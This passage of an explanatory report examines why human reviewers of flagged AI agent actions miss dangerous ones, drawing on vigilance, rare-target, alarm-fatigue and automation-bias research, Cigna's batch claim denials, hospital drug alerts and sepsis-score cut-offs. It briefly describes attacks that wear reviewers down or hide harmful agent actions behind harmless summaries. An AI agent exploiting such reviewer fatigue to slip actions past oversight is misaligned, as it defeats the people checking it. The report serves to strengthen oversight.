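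Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who had missed a hidden error rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display of an agent's steps that made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. Operators therefore learn very little when reviewers tell them they are coping.

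Review time is more informative. Dissanayake's programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the error, so the difference in checking time was smaller. A long review also doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the request. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants who read the full log typically took 39 seconds per decision and still approved a third of the unsafe requests. Very short times are easier to interpret, because below some point nobody could have read the request.

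### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

A well-documented case comes from American health insurance. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum examined the insurer Cigna's internal records on a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its software checks whether Cigna considers the test or treatment on a claim necessary for the diagnosis given. If not, the software marks the claim for denial and a Cigna doctor signs off. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

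Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, which would take about 40 hours at that pace. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. The doctors could not have examined the claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each. A high rate of agreement with the software would not have shown this on its own, because the software might have been nearly always right.

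Complaints would have exposed few of the denials, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one physician's own blood test, which confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency, and then rejected his appeal. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

Cigna disputes this account. It says that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it matches codes without using AI. It also says that the check takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care, that physicians can resubmit denied claims with a corrected diagnosis code, and that its medical directors do review claims whose codes don't match. The Associated Press (2023) reported that patients brought a class action in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had failed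 to examine claims individually as state law requires.

The 94% figure doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how doctors handled the other 6%. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about how many cases each doctor had handled, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. If matching codes is too simple to need a doctor, as Cigna could fairly argue, then the signature protects nobody and it would be more accurate to call the denials automatic. The same is true of an agent's action that somebody approved in a second or two, even if it is logged as reviewed by a human.

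## Why do reviewers miss more when most items are harmless?

A reviewer who approves a dangerous action may have read it and misjudged it, or may have barely looked because the last hundred were fine. Psychologists have studied both kinds of failure since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch radar screens, read X-rays or respond to alarms. They distinguish four causes. Attention fades during long periods of monitoring (the vigilance decrement). People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). They respond less often to alarms that are usually false (the cry-wolf effect). They also check less when a machine is checking too (automation bias). Raising the lower threshold helps with only some of these causes.

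### Poor discrimination or a strict standard

In signal detection theory, reviewers miss more dangerous actions when their criterion rises or their sensitivity falls. The theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, which is stronger on average for dangerous actions than for harmless ones. Because the two groups overlap, the reviewer has to choose a level of apparent danger above which to refuse an action. This level is the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart. It is the distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the groups' shared standard deviation.

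Reviewers can miss more dangerous actions because their sensitivity has dropped or because they have adopted a stricter criterion for refusing. Only the stricter criterion also leads them to refuse fewer harmless actions, so an operator who counts only the misses can't tell which has happened.

Different causes of missed errors need different remedies. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some programmers ran generic checks that produced no evidence of the hidden error, and others had the evidence but misread it. Telling them to be more suspicious might only have made them distrust good code.

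The best criterion depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost down should refuse an action when the probability that it is dangerous, times the cost of approving a dangerous action, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, times the cost of refusing a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, that means refusing when

likelihood ratio > odds against danger × (cost of refusing a harmless action ÷ cost of approving a dangerous one)

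The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a dangerous action would give that impression as a harmless one would. If the two errors are equally bad and half the actions are dangerous, the right-hand side is 1, so the reviewer should refuse any action that seems more likely to be dangerous than harmless. If 1% are dangerous, the right-hand side is 99. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, assuming that impressions of dangerous and harmless actions follow bell curves of the same width.

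| Share of items that are dangerous | Cost of a miss, relative to a wrong refusal | Likelihood ratio needed to refuse | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1 | 2% | 56% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

If approving a dangerous action is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the same reviewer should miss 16% of dangerous actions in a queue where half the actions are dangerous, and 90% in a queue where 1% are. Some misses are therefore a reasonable response to rarity, and more training or alertness would not remove them. But how many are reasonable depends heavily on how bad each error is. If approving a dangerous action is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the reviewer should need no more evidence to refuse an action in the 1% queue than in the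 50% queue with equally bad errors. For an action that would wipe a production database, 99 times seems low, if anything.

### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth devised a test for the British air force, which needed people to watch radar screens. Volunteers watched a clock-like dial for over two hours and reported when its hand occasionally moved two steps instead of one. Even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for that long, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

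Mackworth found a robust decline in vigilance after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* summarises later research, which puts the decline within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

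Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Early reviews found that people nearly always became stricter as a watch went on, but only sometimes less sensitive. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them (average effect size 0.71). Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of these tasks were so easy that people made almost no false alarms. When false alarms have no room to fall, a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity.

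Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, the harmless words included near misses, such as animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets and the near misses, people had become stricter about what they counted as a target but no less sensitive. Other researchers have disputed the study's methods, and Klein and Feltmate think we can't conclude from it that sensitivity never falls.

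People may also stop looking for a while, and the usual calculation makes this look like the other two. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2, who catches 84% of dangerous actions and refuses 16% of harmless ones, starts approving every second action unread. The two figures drop to 42% and 8%. Calculating from those figures gives a d′ of 1.2 and a much stricter criterion, although the reviewer still judges the actions they read as well as before.

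It is unclear how far these findings apply to approval queues, because Mackworth's targets vanished within moments, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's longer sessions looks like a vigilance decrement, but Mackworth's task is closer to that of a user who watches an agent's commands scroll past and has to interrupt in time.

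### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that rarity causes people to miss targets even when the image stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that this differs from vigilance experiments because screeners look at each image for as long as they like before moving on, much as a reviewer does with a prompt. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer.

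Experts also miss more when most cases are harmless. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. They added the X-rays slowly enough that only about 1% of the radiologists' cases had cancer, up from 0.3%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

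| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven can't have been too faint to see. The fall in false positives was small enough to be due to chance. The clinic and laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

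Signal detection theory suggests that a stricter standard only partly explains the extra misses. On the same bell-curve assumptions as before, the likelihood ratio the radiologists required doubled, from about 0.6 in the laboratory to 1.2 in the clinic. The change in base rate would have justified multiplying it by 99 if the consequences of each kind of error had stayed the same. Their d′ was also lower in the clinic, about 1.4 instead of 1.8. If they had only become stricter, a miss rate of 30% would have come with about 10% false positives, not 20%. This is a rough calculation from 50 cancers, and pooling 14 readers with different standards lowers d′ by itself. Still, some of the extra misses may have a less defensible cause than caution.

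One possible reason is that reviewers' minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. The title suggests that they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, reviewers' misses seldom come from a judgment that danger is unlikely.

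Airport screeners also did better when threats were common. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners looked at X-rays of five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They spotted more of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again. Wolfe's group had already tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but false alarms also rose, which suggests that the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target.

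How rare each kind of target is may matter as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items. Similarly, even if one in six agent actions escalated to a reviewer is dangerous, most of the dangerous ones may be careless deletions, and a disguised data theft might come up once a year.

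The effect can also reverse when people get no feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether dots were blue or purple, and the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% partway through. People who learned after each answer whether they were right became stricter about what counted as blue. Those who got no feedback became more lenient and called more ambiguous dots blue. In both groups, the ability to tell the two colors apart barely changed.

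Reviewers of agent actions get lopsided feedback. A user whose harmless request is refused will complain within minutes, but a wrongly approved action may not be discovered for weeks, if ever. This probably makes reviewers drift towards approving too much.

### Alarms that are usually false

The cry-wolf effect concerns whether people respond to an alarm at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

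Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, but a person who matches, responding to a random 75%, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching is an even poorer strategy when missing a real alarm is worse than answering a false one. At the invented company, where 17% of the two-stage classifier's flags are correct, the reviewer should examine every flag as long as ignoring a dangerous action is at least five times as bad as examining a harmless one. A reviewer who matched would examine only about one in six. Real reviewers should do better than that, because they can usually see some of the action before deciding how closely to look.

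Changing expectations may explain part of the vigilance decrement, the decline in detections over the course of a monitoring task. Klein and Feltmate describe a re-analysis of 30 studies which suggested that people start out expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are.

People can also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, even when the warning is correct. This effect, called habituation, is a familiar complaint about security prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described it as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation, with users getting used to confirmation prompts and beginning to approve actions without scrutiny. Companies' statements are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they agree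 with what many developers told Salerno and colleagues about their own habits.

Attackers can also exploit habituation. The same document describes work by Google DeepMind researchers, who expect some attacks to wear reviewers down deliberately with requests and others to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

### Trust in the monitor

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, describes the two usual types of error. People commit an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong advice. Complacency, a closely related term, means checking an automated system less often than one should, which leads to failures. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review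 that lack of attention is central to both automation bias and complacency. Both tend to increase when people are busy, according to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*.

More reliable automation can make reviewers miss more. *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people flew a simulated aircraft while an alarm system monitored the instruments. The system was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable it was, the fewer of its misses people caught, and practice over three sessions of about 100 minutes didn't help. But several other studies found that people adjusted their checking quite well.

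A better monitor may be worth having even if reviewers do pay less attention when they use it. Suppose one monitor catches 87% of dangerous actions and its reviewer finds half of the rest, so together they catch 93.5%. A monitor that catches 99.7% would do better even if its reviewer found nothing.

Trust also affects where people look. In experiments on breast X-rays with computer-drawn marks, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a cancer if it lay outside the marks. Similarly, a monitor that highlights one suspicious line of a script could make reviewers more likely to misjudge a harmful line elsewhere in it.

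*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most studies of alarm systems find people rely on them too little. It argues that the final say should go to whichever is better at telling real problems from harmless events, the person or the machine. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier was clearly better at this, so a reviewer would do well to respect its blocks. The danger is in assuming that an action is safe because the classifier didn't block it.

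Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a slower effect in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that people who hand their work to agents lose the skills they need to check it. This would reduce their sensitivity, which a change of criterion couldn't restore. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it's unclear how quickly professional reviewers of agents would lose these skills.

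### How unreliable is too unreliable?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined studies that compared people working with and without imperfect alarms. They estimated that people did worse with an alarm than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. Onnasch and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval for that threshold as 65% to 75%.

The figure is uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the US aviation regulator, using 12 studies, and got 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Onnasch and colleagues tested alarms that caught only 68.75% of critical events. People with these alarms still did better on the monitoring task than those with no alarm, though monitoring took more attention and they did worse on one of their other tasks. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found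 that warnings that were right 80% of the time gave drivers no benefit when the errors included false alarms, but sped up detection by about 0.4 seconds when the errors were only in timing.

A bigger problem with applying the 70% rule to agents is that Wickens and Dixon define reliability as the share of all cases that the machine gets right, including the harmless ones it correctly ignores. At the invented company, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% reliable. Claude Code's quick first stage alone would be about 91% reliable, although only 1.1% of its flags would be correct.

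Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The software passed their 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored, but failed if they counted none. They also tried to establish a minimum precision and couldn't. So an operator shouldn't take the 70% figure to mean that 70% of flags must be correct.

### What a higher threshold changes

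Raising the lower threshold reduces the number of escalations and normally increases the share that are dangerous. That should ease habituation and the cry-wolf effect, and it gives reviewers less reason to use a strict criterion. Adding Claude Code's slower second stage has a similar effect on the queue, so its figures give some idea of how large the gain is. The calculation below assumes that the invented company's reviewer has a d′ of 2, applies the best criterion for each queue, and treats a miss as ten times as bad as a wrong refusal.

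| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations a day | 858 | 48 |
| Odds against danger in the queue | 91 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Dangerous actions in the queue | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Share of those the reviewer catches | 46% | 91% |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Harmless actions refused | 15 | 11 |

The smaller queue contains one fewer dangerous action, but the reviewer stops three more. This gain comes entirely from the change in odds and doesn't include any effect of fatigue. The real gain could be smaller, because the radiologists' criterion moved much less than the formula would justify and the actions left after a good second stage are probably harder to judge.

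Raising the threshold means fewer escalations over the same shift, so reviewers spend more time waiting. With 48 escalations in eight hours, one arrives every ten minutes on average, and the reviewer's job is rather like a radar operator's. Grouping escalations into review sessions of about 20 minutes would avoid most of the waiting, but only for actions that can be held until the next session or have already run.

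With fewer false flags, the reviewer sees fewer of the monitor's mistakes and may come to trust it more. It may help to hide the monitor's risk score until the reviewer has made a first decision. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 21% of cancers when they used the computer's marks to confirm their search, compared with 32% when they used them interactively, with no increase in false alarms.

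## What have hospitals learned from alerts that clinicians override?

Hospitals have many years of records of how busy clinicians respond to warnings during real work. The warnings come from clinical decision support, software that checks a patient's electronic record and advises the clinician. Clinicians dismiss most drug warnings, but few hospitals have checked whether those dismissals were right, so the high dismissal rate is weaker evidence of alert fatigue than people often assume.

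### A drug alert from trigger to response

Suppose a patient takes sertraline, an antidepressant, and a doctor prescribes tramadol, a painkiller. Both drugs act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the nervous system, and together they occasionally cause a dangerous excess called serotonin syndrome. A typical system handles the order like this:

1. The doctor enters the order for tramadol.
2. The software compares it with the patient's other medicines and finds the pair in a database of known interactions, which also grades their severity.
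3. If the hospital has chosen to interrupt doctors for interactions of that severity, a pop-up appears and the doctor has to respond before continuing.
4. The doctor changes or cancels the order, or overrides the alert, often picking a reason from a menu, such as "Will monitor".

The severity setting acts as a lower threshold, and overriding an alert is equivalent to approving a flagged agent action. The override may well be right. The patient may have taken both drugs for years without trouble, or the doctor may have chosen a low dose and explained which symptoms to watch for.

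*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that many physicians who dropped an order after an alert later prescribed it again. The study therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A simple log of clicks would miss these overrides.

### How many overrides are mistakes?

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. They estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

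The share of overrides judged inappropriate varies far more between studies, from 3.2% to over 90%. At the average override rate, the low figure would mean about three inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, and the high one about 72. The override rate alone is therefore almost useless for judging how well clinicians respond to alerts.

Some of the variation comes from the alerts themselves. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals whose software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%, which was probably hard to avoid with more than three alerts per medicine.

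*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports on primary-care practices, linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, that had removed many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts over three years. The researchers then examined 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode the most, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as serotonin syndrome and sharp falls in blood pressure.

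If the sampled overrides were typical, clinicians accepted 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly overrode 41 and wrongly overrode 19. Even if every acceptance was correct, they acted on only 40 of the 59 alerts that deserved it, a rough catch rate of 68%. The true rate may be higher, because the sample came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Although clinicians overrode most alerts, this estimate is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

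Overrides judged inappropriate do seem to be linked to more harm. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describe a study that found 16.5 actual and potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Most inappropriate overrides therefore led to no injury, so a clinician could make many before anything happened to suggest a mistake.

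Alerts also only occasionally prevent harm. Pharmaceutical Press cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert. The analysis estimated that the alerts prevented 402 drug injuries, 49 of them potentially serious. That is about one injury prevented per 700 prescriptions with an alert, and one potentially serious injury prevented per 5,700.

### Why the override rate doesn't measure fatigue

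Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for studies that had measured alert fatigue directly. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one gave a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present, and that rule used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Neither the number of alerts nor the override rate is a good measure of alert fatigue, which undermines many claims about it. If fatigue is measured by the number of alerts, a hospital that halves its alerts has halved fatigue by definition, even if its clinicians read the remaining ones no more carefully. The override rate has the same weakness as the approval rate for permission prompts, because attentive doctors also dismiss useless alerts. Fatigue may still be common, but the hospital literature can't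 show how common it is or how many alerts it takes to cause it.

Ray and colleagues propose detecting fatigue by looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. They also point out that fatigued clinicians should override every type of alert at a similar rate. If the rates differ widely, clinicians are probably reading enough of each alert to tell the types apart, even if they misjudge some.

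Click logs are hard to interpret partly because a quick override looks the same whether the clinician dismissed the alert unread or thought about it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some had failed to notice alerts at all. Others recognised an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it unread, and one said that "you just click through them automatically". But some found an alert useful even when they overrode it quickly, because it had prompted them to think.

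### Too many alerts, or the same ones too often?

Alert fatigue could arise in at least two ways. Clinicians may be overloaded with more information than they can sort through, much of it irrelevant, or they may become desensitised to alerts they see often. Overload calls for fewer and better alerts. Hospitals might reduce desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations using records from 2010 to mid-2013 for 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. These clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The table compares reminder acceptance rates for clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

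| Measure | Acceptance below the median | Acceptance above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients seen per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |

After adjustment for other differences, each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in acceptance, such as from 20% to 14%. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% relative drop. Seeing more patients made no detectable difference. Acceptance was therefore tied more closely to the number of reminders per visit and the share that were repeats than to total workload.

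The study compared different clinicians, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians who get more reminders tend to have sicker patients, for whom a reminder about routine care may be less relevant. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of conditions patients had, but that is a crude measure of how complicated a visit is. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which fits the overload explanation badly but may be due to some unmeasured difference in their patients.

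About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Clinicians may have overridden the repeats out of habit, or because their original reason still applied.

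The test of desensitisation was much smaller because only six new reminders had enough data. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

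A more recent example shows that clinicians can keep accepting a specific alert at a steady rate for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a warning for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024, while the number of alerts rose from 232 to 612 a year. Even at 612 a year, the whole organisation had fewer than two alerts a day, so most clinicians had little chance to tire of them.

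### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

A small number of alerts usually cause most of the interruptions. At Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, 25 of nearly 170 active pop-up alerts produced 90% of all pop-ups, as Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues (2020) report in *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology*. By working on those 25, the hospital cut weekly pop-ups by 39%, from 7,250 to 4,400. At another institution, 11 of 1,500 pop-up alerts accounted for almost half of all overrides, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*.

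Many of the alerts in Ohio went to the wrong people or fired because of design errors. Radiologists and pathologists received alerts meant for the doctors treating the patient. One alert fired several hundred times for a single patient because it would stop only after a nurse completed a form, and the form wasn't mentioned in the message doctors saw. The team found these problems by looking for the patients and clinicians with the most alerts and by reading the comments clinicians typed when they overrode alerts.

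Chaparro and colleagues also checked whether two of the changes had caused problems. After the hospital switched off a reminder to review patients' tobacco history, staff reviewed it just as often as before. After it relaxed an alert about signing admission orders, the share of orders signed within 24 hours fell slightly. Both checks were of paperwork, and the project didn't measure patient outcomes.

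When a hospital removes alerts that clinicians usually override, the override rate can fall even if clinicians treat the remaining alerts as they did before. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The same drop would occur if pharmacists overrode 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, because they would then override 43 of the remaining 50 without changing their behaviour. A falling override rate is therefore poor evidence that an alert programme has improved clinicians' attention or judgment.

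One small trial provides a better test. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a model that suppressed shingles vaccination reminders unlikely to lead to an order. Suppressing these reminders resembles raising a lower threshold. The researchers switched the model on and off over six weeks.

| Weekly average | Model off | Model on |
|---|---|---|
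| Reminders shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Reminders that clinicians interacted with | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Vaccines ordered | 331 | 326 |

The model removed 42% of the reminders, and orders neither fell significantly nor rose. Clinicians seem to have saved time without becoming more responsive to the remaining reminders. Three weeks in each condition may be too short for habits to change, and shingles reminders were only one of many kinds clinicians received.

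Cutting alerts can save only modest amounts of time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites an academic health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each. The stronger reason for cutting alerts is that interruptions can leave other work unfinished. Chaparro and colleagues cite a study in which emergency doctors failed to return to 19% of interrupted tasks.

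Some hospitals have gone further and switched off alerts about serious dangers. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a hospital that disabled its early-warning alerts for children who were getting worse, because staff were already noticing the decline before the software did. The hospital found no evidence that staff escalated cases any later after that. The time staff spent on all its alerts fell from 143 to 65 hours a month.

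A well-timed interruption can also be worthwhile. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a pop-up for patients with bacterial sinusitis raised the share who received the best antibiotic treatment from 7% to 30%. Clinicians typically took seven seconds to respond to it. The hospital had first run the alert silently, recording when it would have fired, which gave the researchers a baseline.

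There is much less evidence about how alerts affect patients' health than about how clinicians respond to them. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed clinical outcomes. Hospitals have removed many alerts without obvious harm, but a rare serious injury would be easy to miss in a project that tracks alert counts for a few months.

### Choosing a cut-off for sepsis warnings

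Sepsis warnings resemble an agent monitor more than drug alerts do, because they depend on a risk score. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an electronic health records company, supplies a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital decides what score triggers an alert.

Researchers usually compare cut-offs by sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases flagged (1 − miss rate), and precision. They also report the number needed to evaluate, which is how many flagged patients staff must examine to find one true case. This number equals 1 ÷ precision, so a precision of 12% means about eight evaluations per true case.

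*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found that the first version of Epic's model performed badly across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays flagged. This ratio is a better measure of what the alert could add than its precision, because clinicians had already acted in most of the other sepsis cases it flagged.

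Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would increase false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also describes 6 as the cut-off that Epic recommended.

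Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it at the Tufts hospitals around Boston. The table counts each hospital stay or emergency visit once. The shares flagged by version 2 are calculated from the published error rates and the share of patients with sepsis.

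| Where, and which version | Cut-off | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | Precision | Evaluations per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 6 | 18% | 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Mass General Brigham, version 2 | 9 | 21% | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Tufts, version 2 | 25 | 14% | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |
| Michigan, version 2 | 14 | 19% | 60% | 13% | 8 |
| Oregon, version 2 | 29 | 15% | 60% | 26% | 4 |
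| Emory (Atlanta), version 2 | 37 | 8% | 60% | 25% | 4 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland), version 2 | 35 | 5% | 60% | 20% | 5 |

The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, although each of the four health systems had tuned the model to its own patients. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases, and perhaps far more. Michigan's cut-off would have led Emory to flag many more patients than it needed to. A hospital can't choose a sensible cut-off without testing the model on its own patients.

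A better model can catch more cases without flagging more patients, which moving the cut-off can't do. At Michigan, version 2 of the sepsis model would flag about the same share of patients as version 1 did in the earlier study, but catch 60% of cases instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. But when Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, version 2 did better at every site and every cut-off.

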